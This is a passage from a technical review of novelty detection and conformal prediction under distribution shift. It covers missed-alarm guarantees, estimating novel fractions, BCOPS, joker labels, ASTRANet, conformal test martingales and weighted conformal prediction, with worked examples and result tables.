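| Letters | 89.8 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 30.5 |
| MNIST | 93.6 | 34.0 | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| Landsat | 90.2 | 34.8 | 92.6 | 42.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2 | 63.8 | 93.2 | 67.8 |
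| Covertype | 91.9 | 79.0 | 93.2 | 81.6 |

The detection rate is within about five percentage points of the target in every case, but the false-alarm rate ranges from almost zero to four in five. On Covertype, the isolation forest barely separates the novel classes from the familiar ones, so catching 92 percent of novel inputs requires flagging nearly every input. The guarantee does not rule out so many false alarms, but the 2022 paper also uses the clean sample to calculate an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Users can check this limit before deploying the system, but they need a better detector to reduce the false-alarm rate.

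The last two columns show how sensitive the method is to π. In the 2018 tests, overstating π by 0.01 or less raised detection by 1 to 5 percentage points and false alarms by 1 to 33.6 points. The Shuttle result shows why. If π is 0.1 but the program uses 0.108, then 7.4 percent of the group it treats as novel is actually familiar. The program can miss at most 5 percent of that group, so even a perfect detector would have to raise some false alarms.

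### Estimating the novel fraction

In some applications, scientists know roughly what share of a sample, π, will be new to the system. Otherwise they have to estimate π from the data, which can only give a lower bound because some novel inputs may look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose a region of the feature space holds 40 percent of the clean sample but only 36 percent of the mixture. Familiar inputs can then make up at most 0.36/0.40, or 90 percent, of the mixture, so π is at least 0.1.

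Even with unlimited data, we can therefore learn only the smallest π that fits. The safety guarantee requires an upper limit on π, but Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2010 that, for a broad class of clean distributions, no method can give a useful upper confidence limit without further assumptions. Suppose a tenth of novel specimens are indistinguishable from familiar ones, and the program uses the smallest π that fits. It then limits misses to 5% only among the other nine tenths. If the threshold passes 95% of familiar inputs, it also passes 95% of the lookalikes, so the true missed-alarm rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%.

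Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators of this smallest π in the 2022 paper:

- **Four kernel estimators** represent each sample as a point in an abstract space and look for the smallest π that leaves a valid distribution for the novel inputs. Two work on the original features and two on anomaly scores.
- **Four classifier-based estimators** train a classifier to tell the clean sample from the mixture. Two of them, C-ROC and ROC, then look for the region where the mixture is thinnest relative to the clean sample, as in the example above. C-PS looks for the point at which the remaining distribution becomes valid. SPY hides some clean examples in the mixture and uses the classifier's scores for them to decide which other members are familiar.
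- **A new bootstrap estimator** tries values of π in increasing order. For each, it measures how far the calculated F_a is from a valid distribution, and it stops when random resampling produces errors of a similar size.

On the artificial data, every estimator except SPY approached the true value of π as the samples grew. The kernel and bootstrap estimators tended to be too high, and C-ROC and ROC too low. On the UCI data, Liu and colleagues left out the kernel estimators because they take so much computation. SPY consistently overestimated π and caused many false alarms. The other four performed about equally well, except that the bootstrap method seriously underestimated π on Covertype.

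They recommend computing the bootstrap, C-PS and C-ROC estimates of π, then using the bootstrap estimate if all three are similar and C-ROC otherwise. This is sensible for accuracy but less convincing for safety, because C-ROC tends to underestimate π, which is the dangerous direction. Using the largest of the three estimates would be more cautious. None of them has a finite-sample guarantee, so a threshold based on an estimated π doesn't have one either.

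### When the novel inputs change

The theorem assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. In effect, it covers unlabelled classes that were already present when the mixture was collected. The guarantee does not apply to an invasive species that reaches the stream a year later. Collecting a new mixture would restore the guarantee, but only after the species had been arriving for long enough to appear in it.

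Like coverage, the missed-alarm rate is only an average, so a system that misses 5 percent of novel specimens might miss every member of one important species.

Liu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for insect surveys but not for settings with an adversary. Someone trying to evade a detector can look for inputs with low anomaly scores, and the proportion of past novelties the detector caught then doesn't indicate how likely it is to catch the next one. They conclude that a PAC guarantee makes no sense in such settings and that another kind of safety guarantee is necessary.

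### When the familiar inputs change

The subtraction also requires the familiar part of the mixture to have the same distribution as the clean sample. Suppose the specialists photographed the clean specimens in a laboratory, and the lighting in the field makes familiar insects look slightly odd. In the earlier example, the program measured F₀ = 0.95 on clean specimens and F_m = 0.86 on the mixture, and calculated a missed-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the true F₀ in the field is 0.93, then 63 of the 140 alarms are false instead of 45. Only 77 of the 100 novel objects raised an alarm, so the true missed-alarm rate is 23 percent. A two-point drop in F₀ has made the program underestimate the missed-alarm rate by 18 points.

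Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, call this kind of change *background shift*. The learner has labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, where a novel class may have appeared and the known classes may have shifted. Chaudhari et al. proved that no algorithm can guarantee better-than-chance results for every such problem, even if a perfect classifier exists. The proof also covers problems that meet an extra condition known to be sufficient when only the proportions of the known classes change.

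They therefore make two stronger assumptions. The first, *separability*, is that some available model can tell novel inputs from familiar ones without error. A new mayfly that looks just like a known one violates this. The second, *overlap*, is that every kind of familiar input in the new setting could also have occurred in the old one, though perhaps less often. Lighting that never occurred in the clean sample violates this assumption. Liu and colleagues need neither, since they allow some novel inputs to score the same as familiar ones and assume no background shift.

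The standard approach is to train a *domain discriminator*, a classifier that separates old data from new, and treat whatever looks most typical of the new data as novel. Under background shift, this classifier may learn the shift instead. If the new setting has more photographs of offices than the old one, offices start to look novel. CoLOR, proposed by Chaudhari and colleagues, instead looks for a model that flags a given share of the new data while flagging as little of the old data as possible. Flagging offices counts against a model, because the old data contain offices too. The right share is unknown, so the network learns several detectors at once, each for a different share. CoLOR keeps the one that flags the most new data while flagging less than 1 percent of the old.

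The test used SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. Indoor scenes were the known classes, and an outdoor scene was the novel class, making up about 7 percent of the new data. Changing the mix of indoor scenes created the shift. The table also includes ARPL, which never trains on the new data, and ANNA, which was designed for images.

| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | Area under precision–recall curve, no shift | Area under precision–recall curve, shift |
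|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ARPL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| ANNA | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The simple discriminator was perfect without a shift, but its precision–recall area fell by almost half with one, while CoLOR's fell only a little. CoLOR's advantage was smaller on other data. On CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.76 for ARPL, and a precision–recall area of only 0.33. On Amazon product reviews, where the novel class was an unknown type of product and the shift was between positive and negative reviews, CoLOR's AUROC was 0.79 and the next best method's was 0.76.

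Chaudhari and colleagues also found that existing methods get much worse as the novel class becomes rarer, which is also when the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires the most data. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a small novel class, CoLOR's rule can reach an AUROC above 0.9 while a domain discriminator does worse than guessing. AUROC measures how well a rule ranks inputs, so this result does not show how many novel inputs a particular threshold will miss.

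## Prediction sets that can say "none of the known classes"

An alarm separates novel inputs from familiar ones, but the stream survey also needs a name for each familiar insect. A prediction set can flag novel inputs and name familiar ones if it has a way to show that no listed label fits. It can be empty or contain one extra entry that stands for all unlisted labels.

With the usual scores, an empty prediction set is poor evidence of novelty. It becomes informative only if each label's score also depends on how unfamiliar the input is.

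### A separate test for each known class

*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) introduced BCOPS, short for "balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets". It gives each known label its own test and returns an empty set if the input fails all of them. Like the missed-alarm method of Liu and colleagues, it needs labelled examples of the known classes and an unlabelled sample from the setting where it will be used, which may contain novel objects. The known classes can differ in frequency between the two samples, but the features within each class must have the same distribution in both.

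For each label k, the score compares two probability densities at the input x:

vₖ(x) = fₖ(x) / (fₖ(x) + f(x)),

where fₖ is the density of class k and f is the density of the whole unlabelled sample. Suppose x is a twig. One stonefly group has a density of 0.001 there, and every other group has a far lower one. Compared only with the other groups, that stonefly is an excellent match. But if the net contains many twigs, f(x) might be 0.3, and vₖ(x) is then about 0.003. The twig scores low for every label.

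Densities are hard to estimate when there are many features, so BCOPS trains ordinary classifiers to estimate vₖ:

1. Split the labelled data and the unlabelled sample at random into two halves, A and B.
2. For each label k, use half A to train a classifier that tells examples of k from the unlabelled objects.
3. For each unlabelled object x in half B, compute pₖ(x) = (1 + number of class-k examples in half B that score no higher than x) / (nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of class-k examples in half B.
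4. Keep every label with pₖ(x) > a. Then swap the halves and repeat.

A new specimen of class k is exchangeable with the labelled specimens of class k in the held-out half, since the classifier saw none of them in training. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − a within each known class, however common the class is and whatever else is in the net. An empty set always omits the true label, so at most a fraction a of familiar insects are wrongly flagged as belonging to none of the known classes. The guarantee does not limit how often insects from unknown classes go unflagged.

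Guan and Tibshirani compared three scores on artificial data with ten features. Two known classes differed only in the first feature. The novel inputs, a third of the test data, resembled the first class except in the second feature. With a = 0.05, coverage was between 94 and 97 percent for all three scores. The other results, in percent, were very different:

| What the score uses | Novel inputs given an empty set | Familiar inputs given only the right label |
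|---|---|---|
| Density of class k alone | 46 | 57 |
| Class k compared with all labelled data | 20 | 94 |
| Class k compared with the unlabelled sample (BCOPS) | 84 | 95 |

The second feature doesn't help a classifier that only has to separate the two known classes. The BCOPS classifiers learn to use it because the unlabelled sample contains inputs with unusual values of that feature. The density score doesn't compare classes, so it often fails to separate even the two known ones.

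On handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 known and 6 to 9 new, BCOPS was better than either alternative at rejecting the new digits, but slightly less precise on the known digits than the score that compares known classes. In a third test, the known classes were normal computer connections and two kinds of attack, and new kinds of attack made up about 3.5 percent of the test data. Guan and Tibshirani estimated that 95 percent of the new attacks would get an empty set with *a* at only 0.05 percent.

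That figure is an estimate because real users don't know which objects are novel. The calculation subtracts the empty sets expected from familiar inputs, much as Liu and colleagues subtract false alarms.

Guan and Tibshirani estimate the number of familiar objects by assuming that each known class has a region of high scores where novel objects never occur. Novel objects that closely resemble a known class violate this assumption. The system then counts some of them as familiar and overstates the share of novel objects it rejects, which makes it appear safer than it is.

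BCOPS also needs enough novel objects in the unlabelled sample to learn from. One undescribed mayfly among thousands of specimens would hardly affect the classifiers. If the lighting differs between the field and the laboratory, every classifier may learn to detect the lighting, and familiar insects would then get empty sets. With only 100 labelled specimens per insect group, each half has 50, so no p-value can be below 1/51. BCOPS could then never return an empty set at a = 0.01.

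In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, de Farias and de Castro (2025) replaced some training labels at random and ran BCOPS with a = 0.05 on two artificial data sets and on handwritten digits. Coverage mostly held, but in all three tests the share of novel inputs with an empty set fell significantly as label noise rose from 0 to 10 percent, then recovered at higher noise levels.

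The fall probably occurs because mislabelled examples lower the score needed to be accepted into a class. If more than 5 percent of the specimens labelled as one stonefly are really something else, they can fill the lowest 5 percent of scores. BCOPS then rejects a twig only if it fits the label even worse than they do. A user who checked only coverage would not notice the problem.

### A placeholder for unseen labels

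An empty prediction set counts as a coverage failure even when the example belongs to none of the known classes. Xie and colleagues, who proved the ceiling on coverage for incomplete lists of labels, avoid this by adding a placeholder called a "joker". It stands for every label that does not occur in the data, so a set that contains it covers any new label.

The joker is useful only if the program leaves it out when there is good evidence that the next label has appeared before. Xie and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis that the next label is new, using a p-value based on how many labels have occurred only once.

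Let M₁ be the number of labels that occur exactly once among n labelled examples. Now add the next example. If m of the n + 1 examples have a label that occurs only once, exchangeability means that the last example is one of those m with probability m/(n + 1). The last label is new exactly when this happens, and in that case m = M₁ + 1, because the new label joins the M₁ labels that had already occurred once. Now consider only collections in which m/(n + 1) is at most some number u. In these, the last label is new with probability at most u. Therefore

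p = (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

satisfies P(the label is new and p ≤ u) ≤ u. With 999 examples and 49 labels that occur once, p = 50/1,000 = 0.05. The formula is almost the same as the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next specimen belongs to an unseen species, M₁/n, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

This p-value is the same for every input. If the program leaves out the joker whenever p is 0.05 or less, the joker is missing from every set and the program misses every new label. The guarantee still holds, because it limits these misses as a share of *all* examples. With a cutoff of 0.04, the joker would be in every set. Xie and colleagues proved that no fixed formula based only on how often labels occur can give a smaller valid p-value.

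Anomaly scores make the test depend on the input. The program trains a detector on examples whose labels occur at least twice, then computes

p(x) = (1 + number of once-seen examples with an anomaly score no higher than that of x) / (n + 1).

Suppose only four of the 49 once-seen specimens look as ordinary as the new one. Then p(x) is 5/1,000, or 0.005, which is good evidence that the label is old. If x looks stranger than all 49, p(x) returns to 0.05. With a limit of 0.01, the program now leaves the joker out for ordinary-looking specimens and keeps it for strange ones. The proof still holds because the detector never trains on specimens with once-seen labels, so the new specimen is exchangeable with them if its label is new.

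A second test asks whether the label could be an old one. If the evidence is strong enough that it is not, the program can return the joker alone. The full method can therefore make three kinds of error, and the user divides the error level a among them:

- **a₁** limits how often the ordinary conformal procedure omits an old label.
- **a₂** limits how often the program omits the joker when the label is new.
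- **a₃** limits how often it returns the joker alone when the label is old.

For example, a = 0.1 might be split into 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. The total error rate is at most the sum of the three, so coverage is at least 1 − a. The sets are larger, however, because the ordinary procedure runs at 0.07 instead of 0.1. If the list of K labels is complete, setting a₂ to (K + 1)/(n + 1) removes the joker from every set, because at most K labels can occur once. With 54 labels and 5,400 specimens, this uses only about one percentage point of the allowed error.

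Xie and colleagues choose the split by cross-validation, looking for small sets with few unnecessary jokers. The coverage proof does not apply to this choice because it requires a split fixed in advance, but coverage held in their experiments. On simulated data with 2,000 labelled examples, the method met its 90 percent coverage target even when about a third of new examples had new labels. It used the joker far less often with anomaly scores than with label counts alone. On photographs of celebrities, it met its 80 percent target with anywhere from 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs.

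They also changed how they divided the data. A label's only example is more useful for training the classifier than for calibration, so they put all such examples in the training set and weighted the calibration scores to correct for the imbalance. This made the prediction sets considerably smaller.

The method assumes that new labels come from the same source as the old ones. The celebrity photographs meet this assumption, because the next photograph comes from the same collection and may show someone new. The Oregon insect collection, with about 100 specimens for each label, does not meet it. No label occurs only once, so M₁ is 0 and p = 1/5,401 for every input, including a twig. The program would therefore treat new labels as very rare and leave the joker out. For the method to work, the entomologists would have to label random samples from real nets, including the leaves and worms.

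### Spectra from excluded classes

A survey telescope can find about 100,000 possible *transients* a year, objects such as supernovae that brighten suddenly and then fade. Sasli and colleagues built ASTRANet to classify them from their spectra. It sorts them into seven classes and is about 87 percent accurate on objects that belong to those classes. Along with a label, it returns a conformal prediction set and a separate p-value based on anomaly scores. The team tested it on 289 spectra from 11 classes left out of the classifier's training, including novae and the afterglows of gamma-ray bursts.

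The prediction sets use the network's class probabilities, and they failed in the usual way, by giving most of the excluded spectra a single label. At a = 0.10, 77.5 percent of these spectra got one, compared with 89 percent of familiar spectra. All of these labels for excluded spectra were wrong, because the true class was not on the list, but some were close. One of the seven listed classes was "cataclysmic variable", a kind of double star, and novae are cataclysmic variables in eruption.

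Sasli and colleagues call an empty set a strong sign that an object belongs to no known class. At a = 0.20, 40 percent of the excluded spectra got an empty set. But with an 87 percent accurate classifier, at least about 7 percent of familiar spectra should also get one. If only 1 in 100 spectra were novel, most empty sets would belong to familiar objects.

The anomaly detector combines 16 scores from four families. Some measure the network's uncertainty, some measure distance from known classes, some measure the density of nearby training data, and two are hybrids. The table shows how many of the 289 excluded spectra each version flagged at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

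| Detector | Excluded spectra flagged |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty, 4 scores | 22 |
| Hybrid, 2 scores | 26 |
| Density, 4 scores | 80 |
| Distance, 6 scores | 86 |
| All 16 combined | 99 |
| All 16 combined, after training on other rare spectra | 238 |

The improvement was greatest for novae. The four families, each used alone, flagged only 4 of the 67 spectra labelled as novae, while the final version flagged 54. Although Sasli and colleagues attribute such gains to combining the families, their figures suggest that most of the improvement came from the extra training. Without that training, the combined detector flagged 99 of the 289 spectra, fewer than the 106 flagged by at least one of the four families, although using four detectors side by side also allows more false alarms.

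The extra training, called *outlier exposure*, teaches the network to assign low confidence to sample anomalies and to place them far from every known class. Sasli and colleagues divided the rare spectra into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so no detector scored a spectrum it had trained on. But the parts were stratified, which normally means that each contains a similar mix of classes, so the detector had probably trained on other novae. If so, its 54 detections show that it can recognise a rare class from a few dozen examples, which is easier than detecting a class absent from its training data.

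### Calibrating within bands of anomaly score

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent can have a much higher rate for some inputs than for others. When Sasli and colleagues sorted familiar spectra into five equal bands by anomaly score, the standard threshold flagged none in the two lowest bands and 17.6 percent in the highest. Astronomers would mostly look at spectra in the highest band, so the false-alarm rate they saw would be far above 5 percent.

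To correct this, they divide the calibration spectra into cells by predicted class and band of anomaly score. For each cell, they set a threshold of classifier uncertainty that only a fraction a of its calibration spectra exceed. The system flags a new spectrum if its uncertainty is above the threshold for its cell. If a cell has fewer than ten calibration spectra, the system uses the threshold for the whole class. With a = 0.05, the false-alarm rate was between 4.6 and 4.9 percent in every band.

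These figures describe familiar spectra only, and the correction may make novel ones harder to detect. A blazar that resembles a known class but has a high anomaly score is now compared only with familiar spectra that have similar scores, and the system flags it only if the classifier is unusually unsure. The system gave one blazar in the test a 92.7 percent probability of being a cataclysmic variable, and all six of its networks agreed on that label. The blazar's prediction set at a = 0.05 contained only the wrong class. Its separate anomaly p-value was 0.046, just low enough to flag it.

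### A claim about arbitrary shift

Sasli and colleagues write that ASTRANet's guarantees "remain valid under arbitrary distribution shift", but elsewhere they add that the calibration set must remain exchangeable. The proof requires it to be exchangeable with new spectra from familiar classes, which rules out most shifts. If a new spectrograph adds noise, familiar supernovae may all look stranger than the calibration spectra, and the false alarm rate can rise far above a.

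As long as the distribution of familiar spectra stays the same, the rate at which they are wrongly flagged as novel does not depend on how many novel objects arrive or what they look like. This is useful to a survey, but it is the standard guarantee of a conformal outlier test, and it does not limit how many novel objects the test misses.

The paper also wrongly describes 1 − p as a calibrated probability that the label is wrong. For familiar spectra, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1 − p is above 0.5 for about half of them, even though the classifier is right about 87 percent of the time. The probability that the label is wrong also depends on how common novel objects are.

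### The closest match to the 2015 proposal

The 2015 abstract proposed building anomaly scores into conformal prediction, so that a twig would fit none of the 54 insect labels. BCOPS comes closest. Its scores come from classifiers instead of anomaly detectors, but they measure how unfamiliar an input is within each label's own test. An input that fails every test gets an empty set. ASTRANet uses real anomaly detectors but keeps their scores out of its prediction sets, so the blazar could get both a confident wrong label and an alarm. This is closer to the design Fern and Dietterich suggested in 2016, which puts a detector alongside the conformal predictor. Xie and colleagues put anomaly scores into the prediction set, but only to decide about labels from the same source as the old ones.

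BCOPS does not meet the abstract's other aim, safety under "arbitrary changes in the input distribution". It allows new classes to appear and known classes to become more or less common, but it assumes that the distribution of inputs within each known class stays the same. It also needs an unlabelled sample of the novel objects before it can learn to reject them, so it offers little protection against the first Onewheel a car encounters.

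## When the inputs change over time

BCOPS and the missed-alarm method of Liu and colleagues both assume that familiar inputs look the same in use as in the labelled data. That assumption is likely to fail over a season of stream sampling, as rain clouds the water, young insects grow, and someone replaces the camera. The system then needs to detect the change and, if possible, correct its predictions.

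### Three kinds of change

The probability of an input x with label y can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, more photographs come from cloudy water, but a given photograph is as likely as before to show a particular species. In *label shift*, the class frequencies P(y) change but P(x | y) does not. A warm spring might bring more mayflies, but they would look the same as before. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) distinguishes label shift from other changes.

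In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If a new microbial strain is especially severe in children, a child with the same record is now at higher risk than before.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to detect covariate shift. They usually reveal label shift too, because a different mix of species produces a different mix of photographs. But concept shift can leave P(x) unchanged, and then detecting it requires new labels.

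A visible change may also be harmless. If a hospital starts admitting more young adults, whose sepsis risk is easier to predict, the software may become more accurate. But Dietterich (2025) warns in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that errors can be arbitrarily large if the system mostly receives inputs that its training data covered poorly.

### Comparing two windows

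A standard way to detect a change, described by Dietterich in 2017, is to compare the latest k inputs with the k before them using a *two-sample test*. For example, the program can compare the average anomaly scores of the two windows. It then shuffles all 2k scores many times, splits each shuffled list in half, and counts how often the averages of the halves differ by at least as much as those of the real windows. If the data are exchangeable, the real difference should rank in the top 5 percent of the shuffled differences only about 5 percent of the time.

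Comparing the average scores of two neighbouring windows of k inputs takes time to reveal a change, because the recent window contains some old data until k inputs after the change. A shorter window reduces the delay but makes the test less sensitive. If the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 0.2 for k = 50 and 0.02 for k = 5,000. Windows of 50 can therefore reveal a rise of 0.5 in the average score, but a rise of 0.05 needs windows of about 5,000. A slow drift may never trigger an alarm, because neighbouring windows always have similar averages.

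Repeating the test also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, 100 independent tests on unchanged data have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### A bet against exchangeability

A *conformal test martingale* keeps the chance of a false alarm low however long the monitoring lasts. The program gives each new input a conformal p-value by comparing its score with the scores of all earlier inputs, instead of those of a fixed calibration set. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

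An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will not be evenly spread. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a payoff function whose average between 0 and 1 is 1. One function Prinster and colleagues use is 1.5 − p, which multiplies the gambler's capital by up to 1.5 when p is small and by as little as 0.5 when p is large. If the data are exchangeable, the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it. A process with this property is a *martingale*.

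In the run below, the p-values are invented, and the data change after the third input.

| Input | p-value | Multiplier (1.5 − p) | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.11 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 2.99 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 4.37 |

If later p-values stayed near 0.05, the capital would pass 100 at the 14th input after the change. Suppose the program raises an alarm when the capital reaches c. A gambler who stops at that moment cannot expect to finish with more than the initial unit, because every bet is fair. If the capital reaches c with probability r, the expected final capital is at least rc, so rc ≤ 1 and

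P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

This is *Ville's inequality*. With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, even if the monitoring never stops.

The drawback is that detection can be very slow. On unchanged data, the bet 1.5 − p typically loses about 4 percent of the capital per step, and the average capital across runs stays at 1 only because a few runs gain an enormous amount. After 1,000 unchanged inputs, the capital is typically around 10⁻²⁰. Even if every later p-value is 0.05, it then takes about 135 inputs to reach 100, compared with 13 from a capital of 1. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the period before the change.

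They fix this by dividing the initial unit among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each step. A gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. The combined bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies, and the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. In one simulation, this made detection about 350 times faster for the latest change tested.

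Users who can tolerate an occasional false alarm may prefer to control the *average run length*, the expected number of inputs until one occurs. With an average of 10,000 inputs, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually and could still come early. The version by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also limits the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 inputs to 1 percent.

### Ignoring harmless changes

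An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any change, such as an increase in young patients. Prinster and colleagues therefore give earlier examples more weight if similar inputs have become more common. The resulting *weighted* martingale tests whether the estimated covariate shift can explain the new prediction errors.

The WATCH system runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it rises far enough, the system starts estimating weights. The other uses prediction errors, so it needs labels. If both rise, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to help. If only the second rises, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

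In a test on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 inputs. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had gone up. The weighted martingale did not, and the system's prediction intervals narrowed while coverage stayed on target.

They also tested concept shifts, comparing WATCH with an older method that directly tracks how often prediction sets miss the true label. The table gives the average number of inputs between the change and the alarm. The strict columns limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, and the others allow a false alarm after 20,000 inputs on average. For the older method, the table uses the better of two versions.

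| Data set | WATCH, strict | Tracking misses, strict | WATCH, average run | Tracking misses, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 188 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the strict limit, but its advantage was much smaller when occasional false alarms were acceptable. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weights help by reducing unnecessary alarms.

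The paper's main theorem requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. The first four versions left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues added it in the fifth, with a counterexample to the original statement. The simple covariate shifts that WATCH tests for satisfy the condition.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

Data from a single stream are often not exchangeable, even when conditions are stable. For example, consecutive frames from a car's camera are almost identical. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series in *The Premise Is the Problem*. When a model makes a new forecast at every step, consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values that later serve as their labels, so their errors rise and fall together.

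Han and colleagues ran a controlled test in which nothing changed, using a threshold that should produce false alarms in at most about 3 of 60 runs. When each forecast had fresh labels, 2 or 3 runs crossed the threshold, but 58 or 59 did when the labels overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in this test.

The monitors also raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on real streams, including electricity use and weather, without artificial corruption. Those streams may contain genuine changes, so the controlled test is better evidence that the alarms can be false.

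Updating a model after deployment can hide a change from a monitor that tracks only the updated model's errors. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, a program that corrected a model's forecasts adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps. The corrected forecasts' errors then gave little sign of the change, while the original model's errors stayed high. A monitor should therefore also track the original model. When the true values arrived after realistic delays, the corrected forecasts were worse than the original ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

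### Reweighting the calibration set

After an alarm, an agent might switch to a more cautious controller, but a classifier can sometimes repair its prediction sets. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight

w(x) = new density of x / old density of x.

The p-value for label y then becomes

p(y) = (W + w(x)) / (total weight of the calibration set + w(x)),

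where W is the total weight of the calibration examples that score at least as high as y does for the new input. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 photographs from clear water and 20 from cloudy water, but in use 20 percent of photographs are clear and 80 percent are cloudy. Each clear photograph gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each cloudy one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. Cloudy photographs are harder to identify, so suppose the ten highest calibration scores come from four clear photographs and six cloudy ones. With a = 0.1, ordinary prediction sets miss the true label for roughly 5 percent of clear photographs and 30 percent of cloudy ones. After the change, they miss it 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 percent of the time.

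The calibration weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100, and a new cloudy photograph's own weight of 4 brings the total to 104. If at least two cloudy calibration photographs score at least as high as a label, its p-value is at least (8 + 4)/104 = 0.115, so it stays in the set. If only one does, along with all four high-scoring clear photographs, the p-value is (5 + 4)/104 = 0.087 and the label drops out. The set therefore omits the true label only if its score is among the two highest of 21 cloudy scores, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5 percent.

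Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples carry most of the total weight. A common formula for the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 31 for these 100 photographs.

Estimating the weights requires no new labels. A classifier can learn to tell old inputs from new ones, and its odds that x is new are proportional to w(x). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Under an artificial covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the true values. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones.

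### Where the old density is zero

Suppose the survey adds an infrared camera, but the calibration set contains no infrared photographs. The old density of an infrared photograph is zero, so its weight is infinite. As w(x) grows, p(y) approaches 1 for every label, and the prediction set expands to the whole list. In the example above, this happens once w(x) exceeds about 11. If the photograph shows a known stonefly, the list includes the right label but doesn't narrow the choices, and if it shows a twig, all 54 labels are wrong.

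The theorem excludes such inputs because it applies only if every kind of new input had some probability in the old data. A new mayfly species that looks exactly like a known one meets this condition, but the same photograph can now have a different correct name. This concept shift violates the method's other assumption. The guarantee therefore fails for new classes whether or not they resemble familiar ones.

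Estimated weights can also hide the problem. A classifier may give a twig a moderate weight, and the prediction set may then contain only one label, which is wrong. In one version of the wing experiment, about 2 percent of cases had an estimated probability of exactly 1 that the input was new. Tibshirani and colleagues capped these probabilities at 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. The cap is convenient in a test, but it removes the clearest sign of an unfamiliar input.

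Reweighting has no effect if only the relation between input and label changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a language model whose outputs change under pressure from other participants' answers. The questions are the same as in calibration, so every weight is 1.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, with a target of 95 percent coverage. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent on every data set. The hardest tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and the remaining life of jet engines with a new kind of fault. On the hardest tests, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval.

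In these hardest tests, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85 percent of inputs on average, but its coverage stayed near the target on the rest. On the five data sets that required extrapolation, it abstained on 98 percent. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not reduce abstention, because the small effective sample size was the main cause. Abstaining was the right response to extrapolation, but the few intervals the method did return could still be poor. On the concrete data set, only 67 percent of them contained the true value. For the new engine fault, the sensor readings overlapped with the old ones, so the method could return finite intervals even though its guarantee no longer applied.

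### Adjusting the error level after each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that works without any assumption about how the data change. After each prediction, it compares the prediction set with the true answer and updates the error level:

a_next = a_now + γ(a − error),

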